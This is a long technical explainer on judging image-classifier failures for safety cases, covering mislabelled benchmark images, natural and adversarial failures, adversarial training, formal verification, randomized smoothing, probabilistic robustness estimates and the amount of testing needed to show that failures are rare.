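$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[x\in E\cap R]=\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[x\in R]\times\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[x\in E\mid x\in R].$$

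If one sign in 500 is under snow and the classifier misses a fifth of those, snow accounts for failures on 0.04% of all signs.

### Failures that are really labelling errors

A classifier also fails the test when its answer is right but the official label is wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from several classes. Some errors are hard for non-experts to catch. One snake had the label "Saharan horned viper", but the team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and confirmed that it showed a sidewinder, which looks almost identical.

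Guo used the new labels to check what kinds of pictures a search for failures collects. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Of those for which the annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Only 11% were the hard images such a search is meant to find, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model classified correctly.

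The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share $w$ of all labels is wrong, a share $s$ of all pictures gets through the filter, and a share $c$ of the mislabelled ones gets through, then the share of wrong labels in the final collection is

$$\theta = \frac{w\,c}{s}.$$

About 21% of the mislabelled pictures were counted as errors for all 66 classifiers, compared with only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled pictures made up 11.1% of the full set ($w$), and 3.8% of all pictures were errors for every classifier ($s$), so 61% of these shared errors were mislabelled pictures ($\theta$). Better classifiers raise this share because they get more of the correctly labelled pictures right. Among the mistakes of a single model, the share caused by wrong labels rose from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate classifier in the group.

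Checking pictures by hand helps keep wrong labels out of a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the ImageNet-A pictures individually. Guo later had one person judge 200 of them without seeing any model's answers, and 10% of the 140 clear cases had a wrong label. That is no worse than ImageNet as a whole, though the sample is small and the interval runs from 5% to 16%. Volkov and colleagues had earlier estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures, or 5.8%, had wrong labels, based on cases where two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. ImageNet-Hard has worse labels. Half of its pictures come from ImageNet, and for about a third of those, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct.

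Some pictures are still hard for classifiers after those with bad labels are removed. Guo took 5,735 pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept only the 444 for which two independent relabelling projects agreed that the picture showed its labelled class and no other class on the list. On average, 36 other models classified 22% of the original 5,735 correctly and 44% of the remaining 444, compared with 79% of the full validation set.

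### The design domain and the cost of the search

A failure on a correctly labelled image matters to a product only if the product could encounter such an image. Misclassifying dragonflies, for example, doesn't matter for a car. The relevance of a failure is less obvious when the image comes from a tool that looks for untested combinations of conditions. Sahu and Carlan mention sun with snow and a rainbow as a combination that such a tool might propose, and advise engineers to filter the proposals by how likely they are in real life. That makes sense for chance failures, but for attacks engineers should filter by whether somebody could arrange the conditions, which is much easier with a sticker on a sign than with a rainbow.

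The amount of searching needed to find a failure also matters. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit and had the classifier label the result. It took a median of six tries to produce an error, without any access to the model's weights or training data. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be roughly one in nine. Anyone could mount this attack, and a similar image could occur by accident on a form where somebody has crossed out a number.

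Random testing found no errors in a network that told two concentric spheres apart, but a gradient attack did. How hard a failure is to find therefore depends on the search method as much as on the classifier. A useful report of failures states the method, the access it needed to the classifier, how many attempts failed, and why the search stopped. Without the number of failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether a weakness took six tries to find or six million.

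### From failing images to causes

Fifty failures are more informative if they share one cause, because engineers can predict when the next one will happen and try to prevent it. If the causes are unrelated, engineers can do little beyond improving training in general. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) compared 99 ways of sorting failing images by cause.

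The best of these methods uses a network already trained on general photographs to turn each failing image into a long list of numbers describing its content. An algorithm called UMAP compresses each list while keeping similar images close together, and another called DBSCAN then searches for dense groups. An engineer looks at some images from each group and names what they share, such as a bag lying in a child seat. In an earlier user study by the same researchers, people could identify the cause from five random images per group.

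HUDD, one of the group's older methods, computes how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's answer for each failing image, then groups images with similar contributions. In principle, this could bring together images that look different to a person but that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

Attaoui and colleagues tested the methods on six networks for tasks such as following a driver's gaze or detecting a child left in a car. They planted causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so they knew which causes the methods should find. With the best methods, on average 94.3% of the images in a group shared one cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the planted causes. The methods also worked for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. These figures are probably optimistic for field data, because failures on real roads may have several causes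 at once or no identifiable cause.

A feature that many failing images share may be just as common among all images. Suppose 30 of the manufacturer's 50 sampled failures show a low sun. If 6,000 of the 10,000 images show a low sun, the failure rate is 0.5% with or without it, and the sun has nothing to do with the failures. If only 500 do, the rates are 6% with a low sun and 0.2% without it, so the sun, or something that comes with it, is very likely causing failures. Engineers can't make this comparison from a collection of found failures, because they also need the images that the classifier got right, so they have to go back and sample.

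Once engineers know what causes a group of failures, they can judge how serious those failures are. Attaoui and colleagues contrast two cases from car interiors. Objects in child seats may be very common, but they lead only to false alarms. If the system misreads the driver's gaze, it may not notice that the driver has stopped watching the road. A large group of failures can therefore matter less than a small one. Engineers can also use the cause to find a remedy. For bags in child seats, they could retrain the network on more such pictures or, if that doesn't work, add a radar sensor.

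### Failures that persist and failures that transfer

A car sees a sign from many angles as it approaches, so a picture that fails in only one view is less worrying than one that fails in all of them. Guo's results suggest that many failures depend on the view. ResNet-50 misclassified thousands of correctly labelled ImageNet pictures in the usual central crop, but for 90% of these, at least one of 324 other crops gave the right label. However, a system in use has no way to pick out the crop that gives the right label. Trying the 324 crops also produced the official label for 78% of the pictures where that label was wrong, so with that many tries a classifier can be led to a wrong answer almost as easily as to a right one.

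When the wrong label changes from frame to frame, as it did for the swimming alligator, other software in the car might detect the changes and treat the object with caution. The stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier in most video frames are a more serious finding than the alligator, because a steady wrong label gives no such warning.

Failures that carry over to other models suggest a weakness in the training data or in a whole family of designs. The failures in ImageNet-A did carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained one network on photographs of places, hoping that it would learn different patterns and so make different mistakes, but it scored only 1.56%. Training on images with small adversarial changes lowered accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%, so resistance to such changes did not protect against these natural failures.

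If an image's label is wrong, we would also expect the failure to persist across views and transfer between models. Guo showed 66 classifiers eight new random views of the pictures they had all got wrong. The classifiers gave the official label only 0.7% of the time, and most of those official labels were incorrect. It's best to check the labels before drawing conclusions from agreement between models.

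### Natural adversarial images since 2019

Models trained on billions of pictures from the web now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly, although its pictures looked like evidence of a deep problem with image classifiers when it appeared in 2019. At that time, a ResNet-50 trained on ten times as much data reached only 11.4% accuracy, and the best design that Hendrycks and colleagues tried reached 28.2%. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model that scores 92.6% without any training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the class name that best matches the picture. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 86.9% for a model that learned from pictures alone, with a simple classifier on top.

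| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ten times as much training data | 11.4% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP 2 | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
| Perception Encoder | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |
| Best of 103 public classifiers | 91.5% (600 pictures) | Guo |

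Perhaps a tenth of the labels are wrong, so the top scores are about as high as they can usefully go. Some of the progress may come from models having seen the pictures before, since Hendrycks and colleagues took them from public websites. Even so, the rise from 2% to over 90% means that these 7,500 pictures, which were evidence about the classifiers of their time, are no longer evidence against a current model.

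Natural failures still occur. ImageNet-Hard was built a few years later, by searching against a stronger model. The best of Guo's 103 classifiers scored 42.2% on it, or 55.5% after Guo added corrected answers to the accepted ones. When a developer reports that a new model passes an old collection of failures, the natural next step is to repeat the search against the new model and see whether failures have become harder to find.

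### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues used ordinary errors to question much of the research on attacks. Most of the defences they surveyed assume an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it slightly. In what they call the test set attack, this attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get the picture wrong. The attack works against every defence with a test error above zero, which included all the defences they surveyed. If the test error is 2%, an attacker with 100 random pictures has an 87% chance that the classifier will get at least one wrong. Many defences raise the test error, which makes this attack easier.

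Gilmer and colleagues give the example of Not Hotdog, an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People on Twitter had posted pictures that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. As far as anyone knows, these people had no special expertise and no access to the model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, if an attacker's goals and abilities are unknown, a classifier that errs on a larger volume of the possible inputs should only be easier to attack.

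Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. The frequency of errors matters in ordinary use, while security depends on whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models, and repeatable every time. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces a single altered copy of each picture, and together these copies have zero volume in the space of possible images. But most undefended models misclassify them, and an attacker can compute them in one step.

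Which of them is right depends on how freely the attacker can choose the picture. In one of the paper's scenarios, a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture past a social network's filter can try one after another, and a lower test error makes this harder. In another, the attacker wants to post a compromising picture of one particular person. This attacker has far fewer pictures to try, and has to alter them if the filter catches them all. The number of other pictures the filter misses then matters little. The sphere experiment also supports Goodfellow, because the errors in it were extremely rare but easy to reach.

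Goodfellow's practical advice is to choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose an ordinary model makes errors on 5% of normal pictures and 90% of attacked ones, while a defended model makes errors on 9% and 50%. If a share $a$ of all pictures comes from an attacker, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when

$$9(1-a)+50a < 5(1-a)+90a,$$

which is the case when $a$ is above about 9%. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, the break-even point for one defended model was 7.1%. That figure holds for one particular attack with ten steps, and a stronger attack could move it. It is also hard to see how a manufacturer would estimate $a$ in advance, since attackers may turn up precisely because they have heard that the attack works.

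Both positions are useful for judging a set of failures, depending on what the attacker needs. If the attacker can submit any image, every error in a random sample is already a working attack. If the attacker needs the classifier to fail on one particular object, the number of errors matters less than whether the method that found them also works on other objects.

### Grounds for dismissing a set of failures

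Some sets of failing images should be dismissed, and the simplest reason is that the classifier was right and the labels were wrong. People who haven't seen the classifier's answers should check the labels, and only the images whose labels they reject should be removed. Even in Guo's strictest collection, where 61% of the labels were wrong, this would leave hundreds of correctly labelled images.

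A manufacturer may also argue that the failing images lie outside the design domain. It then needs evidence that the system recognises such conditions and stops relying on the classifier. Stating the limit in a document isn't enough, because if the domain excludes snow, the camera will still produce images when it snows.

The argument that the failures are too rare to matter requires evidence of how often their causes occur, such as low sun or a snow-covered sign, and how often the classifier then fails. Both should be measured in a random sample from use that is large enough to support the claimed failure rate. The frequency of the exact images is irrelevant, because they will almost certainly never occur again. Somebody also has to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

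Retraining a classifier until it gets its known failures right is, by itself, weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the rest. A repair is convincing if the classifier also succeeds on new images that share the cause of the original failures, and a new search of similar effort finds far fewer failures.

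Harmless consequences are also a good reason, as long as they stay harmless when the failure is frequent. A driver who gets a false alarm about a child seat every day may switch the alarm off.

The rarity of failing images in normal use is no reason to dismiss them when someone may attack the car. The manufacturer has to argue that nobody can get such an image in front of the camera, that nobody would gain from it, or that the rest of the system prevents the harm. Needing many attempts to find a failing image helps only while the attacker is limited to the same slow search. Someone who buys the car and extracts the model from it can use gradients, and may then need very few attempts.

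## What do attacks, random sampling and mathematical proofs each establish?

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes four questions about small changes to a picture: whether any permitted change causes an error, how far away the nearest error is, which permitted change does the most damage, and what share of random changes cause an error. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can search for a change that causes an error, a proof can show that no permitted change does, and random sampling estimates the share that do. The answers can differ widely for the same classifier. An ordinary one may get 98% of slightly noisy pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

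### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack proves that an error exists, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered picture, see the wrong label and measure the change. The only possible dispute is whether the picture still shows the same thing. If an attack finds errors for 40 of 100 pictures, at most 60 have no error within the permitted distance, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on adversarial robustness.

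An attack can fail because there is no error nearby or because the search was poor. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained classifiers, includes a network trained on the most harmful of many random changes to each picture. On CIFAR-10, this network scored 41.8% under a 10-step PGD attack and 33.5% under a 20-step one. A 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its score to zero. A developer who ran only the first attack could have reported that the network was fairly robust.

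Often a search fails because the defence hides the gradient, the slope the attacker follows to find errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the computed slope is zero and the attack stays where it started. The errors remain, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the slope. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. They broke six completely and the other partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, although the designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

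Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It makes scores comparable and catches many weak defences, but it can't adapt to an unusual defence. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attackers were skilled, independent and free to change their method. Even then, nobody can use it to calculate the probability that no error exists, because the attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try.

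### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* is the defence that has held up best. It chooses the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\gamma$ is the largest permitted change. For each batch of training pictures, the computer first attacks the current network, usually with PGD, to find a harmful change $\delta$ to each picture. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered pictures, and repeats both steps with the next batch.

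In *PRBench*, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small network) with ordinary training classified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack. Training the same design on PGD images raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.3%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 83.8%, which tripled its error rate on them. Each pass through the training data also took 30 seconds instead of three. The protection was weaker on new pictures, with accuracy under a 20-step attack 25 percentage points lower on test pictures than on training pictures.

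Larger networks are more accurate on both clean and attacked pictures. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.7% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also got only about 90% of attacked pictures right, since some of the changes alter what the picture appears to show. The ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tabulated still lose some accuracy on clean pictures. The strongest gets about 80% of them right, compared with around 90% for the best ordinary classifiers.

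These are all measurements against particular attacks. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training can also miss errors. It prepares a network mainly for the kind of change it was trained on, and in Ford and colleagues' tests it made classifiers less accurate in fog.

### Proving that no error is nearby

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that the classifier makes no error within a stated distance of a picture. The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network. Suppose one pixel value may vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the first layer doubles the first value and subtracts the second. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program calculates such a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the final range for "stop sign" lies entirely above the range for every other label,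 no permitted change can alter the answer.

The ranges soon become too wide, though. Suppose two units both copy the first pixel, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the range method gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it lets the copies take different values. After many layers of this, the program can't prove some true statements.

Exact methods split the problem into cases instead. A typical unit is off, and outputs zero, when its input is negative. Otherwise it is on and passes its input through unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 50 units that could be either on or off give $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion, so practical tools split only where faster methods give bounds that are too loose. The leading tools can verify image networks with millions of parameters this way. In competitions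 they have also proved statements about an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to the image.

Networks that are easy to verify are usually less accurate, because developers have to train them to keep the ranges narrow. In 2023 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues proved the correct answer for about 35% of CIFAR-10 test pictures against changes of up to 8/255, with a network that got 53% of clean pictures right. Bartoldson's 73.7% under attack is more than twice as high, but a better attack could lower it, whereas no attack within the limit can lower the 35%. A small gap remains because the proof treats the network as a mathematical function, while real computers round numbers as they go. A careful proof has to allow for this.

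### Certificates from noise

*Randomized smoothing* works for networks too large for such proofs, but it certifies a modified classifier. The modified classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture many times, lets the original network label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the original network gives that label with probability $p$ above one half, then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

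$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the modified classifier's answer. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58.

This is the same formula that estimates the distance to the nearest error when the boundary is flat. An attacker who shifts the picture by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them cross into regions with other labels. Of all the shapes those regions could have, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift loses votes fastest. In that worst case the winning label's share falls from $p$ to

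$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|=R$. In the example, a change of size 0.3 still leaves at least 87% of the votes. For an unsmoothed classifier the formula is only a rough guide, but for the smoothed one it is a theorem.

A developer has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for $\sigma=0.25$ is 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise, or far more samples. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved the formula in 2019, certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. To certify its label for the sign in front of it, a car would have to classify thousands of noisy copies of each frame while driving.

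### Rotation, weather and stickers

A radius of 0.58 is very small for a full-sized picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.58 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.0015, less than half a step on the 256-level brightness scale. Concentrating the whole change on one pixel isn't enough to turn it from black to white, which takes a change of size 1.73. Dimming the picture slightly, by lowering every value by 0.05, is a change of size 19.

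A certificate for small pixel distances does not cover most of what happens to a road sign. Stickers change a few hundred pixels completely. Turning the sign by a few degrees moves its edges across the pixel grid, and snow or fog alters most of the picture. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, for example, can allow some dimming but not a white sticker on a red sign.

Researchers have built separate certificates for patches of limited size and for rotations. Zhao also lists two methods from 2022 that estimate how often random changes such as rotations and shifts cause errors. Each method covers only changes that researchers can describe mathematically, and nobody has a formula for all the effects of weather on a sign.

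A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that labels every picture "dog", which makes it perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count stability around a picture as evidence of reliability only if the stable label is correct.

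### Estimating rare errors

*Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a randomly perturbed version of an input is classified correctly:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,],\qquad \|\delta\|\le\gamma,$$

where $\delta$ comes from a distribution that the tester chooses. Zhao considers this more useful than worst-case robustness for safety in places without attackers, where a small enough risk is acceptable and zero is unnecessary. Worst-case robustness then belongs to security.

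If one random change in 50 causes an error, a tester can simply count. If one in several hundred million does, counting takes too long. Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2019, based on *multilevel splitting*, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. It uses the classifier's scores as well as its final label. Let $s$ be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that the classifier errs when $s$ reaches zero. The tester then proceeds in rounds:

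1. Draw 1,000 random versions of the picture and find the level that the top tenth exceed, for example $s=-8$. The probability of getting above −8 is then about 0.1.
2. Keep those 100 versions, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it below −8.
3. Find the level that the top tenth exceed now, for example −6.5, and repeat until many of the versions are errors.
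4. Multiply the fractions together.

If eight rounds each keep a tenth of the versions and 30% of those in the ninth round are errors, the estimated error probability is $0.1^8\times0.3=3\times10^{-9}$. With 100 moves per version in each round, this takes about 900,000 runs of the classifier. Plain sampling would need about 33 billion runs for a standard error of 10%. For an error with probability $1/n$, the number of runs grows roughly with $\log n$ for splitting and with $n$ for plain sampling.

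The method depends on the score rising as the moving copies approach an error. If the classifier correctly labels the versions around a pocket of errors with high confidence, the copies may never reach it, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also applies only to one picture and one distribution of random changes.

### Does adversarial training also help with random changes?

The main finding of *PRBench* is that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. These are its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes drawn evenly up to a limit on each value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

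| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct, changes up to 0.03 | Stays correct, changes up to 0.12 | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| With the most harmful random changes | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| Attacked with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
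| Attacked, from the widest error region (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

AT-PR searches for the attacked image with the largest region of errors around it, rather than the one that makes the classifier's answer most wrong. It gives the best balance in the table but takes more than 50 times as long as ordinary training.

A good average can still include a few very fragile pictures, so the group also counted how many pictures had an error probability of at most 1%. With changes of up to 0.03, this was true of 98.0% of the pictures that the PGD-trained network labelled correctly, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. An error probability of 1% is still very high for a component that people's lives depend on.

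The group concludes that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the "stays correct" columns count only pictures that the network got right before any change. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all randomly changed pictures that each network gets right. For changes of up to 0.03, this is 93% for the noise-trained network, 93% for the ordinary one and 84% for the PGD-trained one. For changes of up to 0.12, it is 66%, 45% and 80% respectively. A manufacturer that expects only slight noise would therefore get more than twice as many wrong labels with adversarial training as with either alternative.

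In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on attacked images but give less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 stayed correct under 80.6% of large random changes, compared with 77.0% for PGD training, with about the same clean accuracy. Under a PGD attack, it scored 32.5% instead of 45.8%, which they see as the intended result of no longer concentrating on the worst case. This trade-off is reasonable for a camera in a locked factory, where attackers have little access, but a poor choice for a car on a public road.

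### Which random changes?

Few manufacturers know the distribution of disturbances their cameras will meet, and the choice of distribution can matter more than the choice of network. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore search for a bad distribution instead of assuming a convenient one. They train a small extra network to propose a mixture of bell-shaped distributions of changes, adjusting it to make the classifier fail as often as possible. All the changes stay within a fixed limit, which is 16/255 for the figures below.

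| CIFAR-10 classifier | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of the pictures that each classifier originally got right. ResNet18 looks better under uniform and Gaussian noise, but ResNet50 looks much better under the learned noise. A safety argument based only on the first column could lead to the wrong choice, unless the developer has evidence that real camera noise is close to uniform.

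Wang and colleagues prove that the result under the worst permitted distribution must lie between the result under attack and the result under any particular permitted noise. If they allow every possible distribution, including one that always produces the same harmful change, the worst case is the same as an attack. Their search doesn't always find the worst distribution. Noise that may depend on the picture can in theory do at least as much harm as noise that may not, yet in one set of tests the classifier was correct 84.2% of the time under learned noise that depended on the picture and 73.3% under learned noise that didn't. The search had clearly missed a more harmful distribution in the first case. Accuracy under learned noise, like accuracy under attack, can only fall as the search improves.

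### From single pictures to a failure rate in use

All these figures describe what happens around test pictures. A safety case needs the failure rate over everything the camera will see, and Dong and colleagues built a model to get from one to the other. They divide the space of inputs into $m$ small cells and write the failure rate $\lambda$ as a weighted sum:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

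$\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability, under the operational profile, that an input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell's inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose three cells receive 90%, 9% and 1% of the inputs and have failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, and more than half of the failures come from the cell that receives 1% of the inputs.

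Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and could stand for a red or green traffic light.

The input space is divided into cells, each of which should contain inputs of only one true class. The cells are slightly smaller than the shortest distance measured between points with different labels, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. This assumes that the existing data show how close the classes really come to each other.

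The profile was estimated by placing a small smooth bump of probability on every recorded point, adding up the bumps, and reading off the probability of each cell. This works only if the recorded points are typical of use. Training sets often aren't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples from every class, so a real project may have to reweight its data first.

The method estimates how often the classifier fails in each cell by drawing random points from the cell and counting errors, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within it. A cell that contains labelled points takes its true label from them. If those points have different labels, the method cautiously counts the whole cell as failing. If the cell has no labelled points, the method treats the classifier's most common answer there as the true label.

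They multiply, sum, and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates. They treat the estimates as independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

The estimated failure rate was 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.490%, but the classifier got 1.8% of the held-back test points wrong. If those points are typical of use, as the method assumes of its data, the test error is a direct estimate of the same rate, and it is nearly four times as high. In a second example with sparse data, the test error was 8.0% and the model's estimate was 0.83%. With dense data, the test error was 0.79% and the estimate was 0.52%.

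Dong and colleagues take the low estimates as a sign that these classifiers are robust, but the pattern also fits a weakness in how the method treats empty cells. The method uses the classifier's own vote as the correct label for an empty cell, so if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the cell counts as free of failures. Sparse data leave more cells empty. They acknowledge that trusting the vote is a strong assumption when the classifier has regions of bad performance, and suggest paying people to label such cells. Until someone does, the tight confidence bound covers only the uncertainty within the method's assumptions.

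### Where the cells run out

The method in this form is impossible for photographs. Dong and colleagues chose a cell width of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which splits the range of each of an image's 3,072 values into ten intervals. That would give $10^{3072}$ cells, almost all of them empty and most containing nothing that looks like a photograph.

They work around this by using a second neural network to compress each picture to a short list of numbers (16 for CIFAR-10) and estimating the operational profile in that smaller space. They then turn the compressed points back into pictures, pick a limited number at random, and use multilevel splitting to measure the failure rate in a small region around each one. The final figure is an average of these rates, weighted by each picture's probability.

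This makes the calculation possible but raises new doubts. The calculation covers only the surroundings of pictures like those already collected, so it leaves out any kind of scene that nobody has recorded. The compression keeps the main object but blurs the background, which may matter to the classifier. The weighting is also questionable. If the collection is already typical of use, picking from it at random gives common scenes their proper weight. Multiplying by each scene's probability then counts that probability twice and understates the importance of rare scenes. Finally, the calculation ignores errors in the estimated profile and in the local failure rates, on the assumption that most of the uncertainty comes from sampling a limited number of pictures.

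The method can still help compare versions of a classifier. Dong and colleagues applied it to a small wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and according to the model's estimates, this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness. In a simulated underwater vehicle with the same type of detector, adversarial training improved the estimate. A developer who looked only at robustness to attack would have preferred the adversarially trained version for both machines.

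The result also covers only chance failures, since an attacker can keep presenting an input from a cell with almost no weight.

### Can attacks put a ceiling on the failure rate in use?

A much simpler approach would be to skip the profile and treat an attack's success rate as an upper bound on the failure rate in use. The argument is that dust, lens flare and faulty sensors can hardly do more harm than a deliberate search for failures. Published defences still fail on a large share of attacked pictures, while safety standards may allow a critical function less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so every defence would miss the standard by a huge margin.

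Wang and colleagues proved that, for changes within a fixed limit, random noise can't cause errors on more pictures than a perfect attack can, which supports part of this argument. But real attacks aren't perfect, so their success rate may be below the true worst case. Snow, glare and unfamiliar objects also change pictures by far more than the limit, and the success rate of an attack that makes tiny pixel changes doesn't set a maximum for the errors they cause. Nor does it set one for the errors the classifier makes on unchanged pictures.

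Even a valid upper bound may be far too high to be informative. AutoAttack made Wang and colleagues' ResNet18 misclassify every picture it had got right, while uniform noise within the same limit caused errors less than 3% of the time. The classifier that distinguished two concentric spheres was similar. An upper bound above the target therefore doesn't show that the true failure rate is above it too.

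Converting the attack results to failures per second of computing, to match a standard that sets a failure rate over time, makes the comparison worse, because a faster processor classifies more pictures per second and would make the same classifier seem more dangerous. The figure does measure how much computing time an attacker needs to produce failing images, which is useful in a threat model.

Ordinary test results are enough to establish that none of these defences has been shown to meet a safety-critical target. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 gets 16% of clean pictures wrong, and a test set of 10,000 pictures could not demonstrate an error rate of one in 100 million even if the network got them all right. The standard also limits dangerous failures per hour, while these tests measure wrong labels per picture. To compare the two, an engineer has to know how many pictures the system classifies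 in an hour and how often a wrong label leads to harm.

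## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

A classifier that fails on one picture in 5,000 still has about a one in seven chance of getting 10,000 randomly chosen pictures right. Engineers can calculate how long an error-free run must be to rule out a given failure rate, but the run is often impossibly long for the rates that safety standards demand of critical functions. The calculation also rests on assumptions that image tests can easily violate.

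### Error-free runs

Suppose a classifier gets each picture wrong with probability $p$, and a tester draws $n$ pictures independently from the operational profile. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. After an error-free run, the tester can reject every value of $p$ that would make such a run less likely than some small number $\alpha$. This leaves

$$p \le 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{n}$$

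at a confidence level of $1-\alpha$. For 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, so the failure probability is below about $3/n$. If errors do occur, the tester looks for the value of $p$ at which so few errors would have a probability of only $\alpha$. To show that a classifier fails less than once in 10,000 pictures, a tester needs about this many:

| Errors seen | Pictures for 95% confidence | Pictures for 99% confidence |
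|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,000 |

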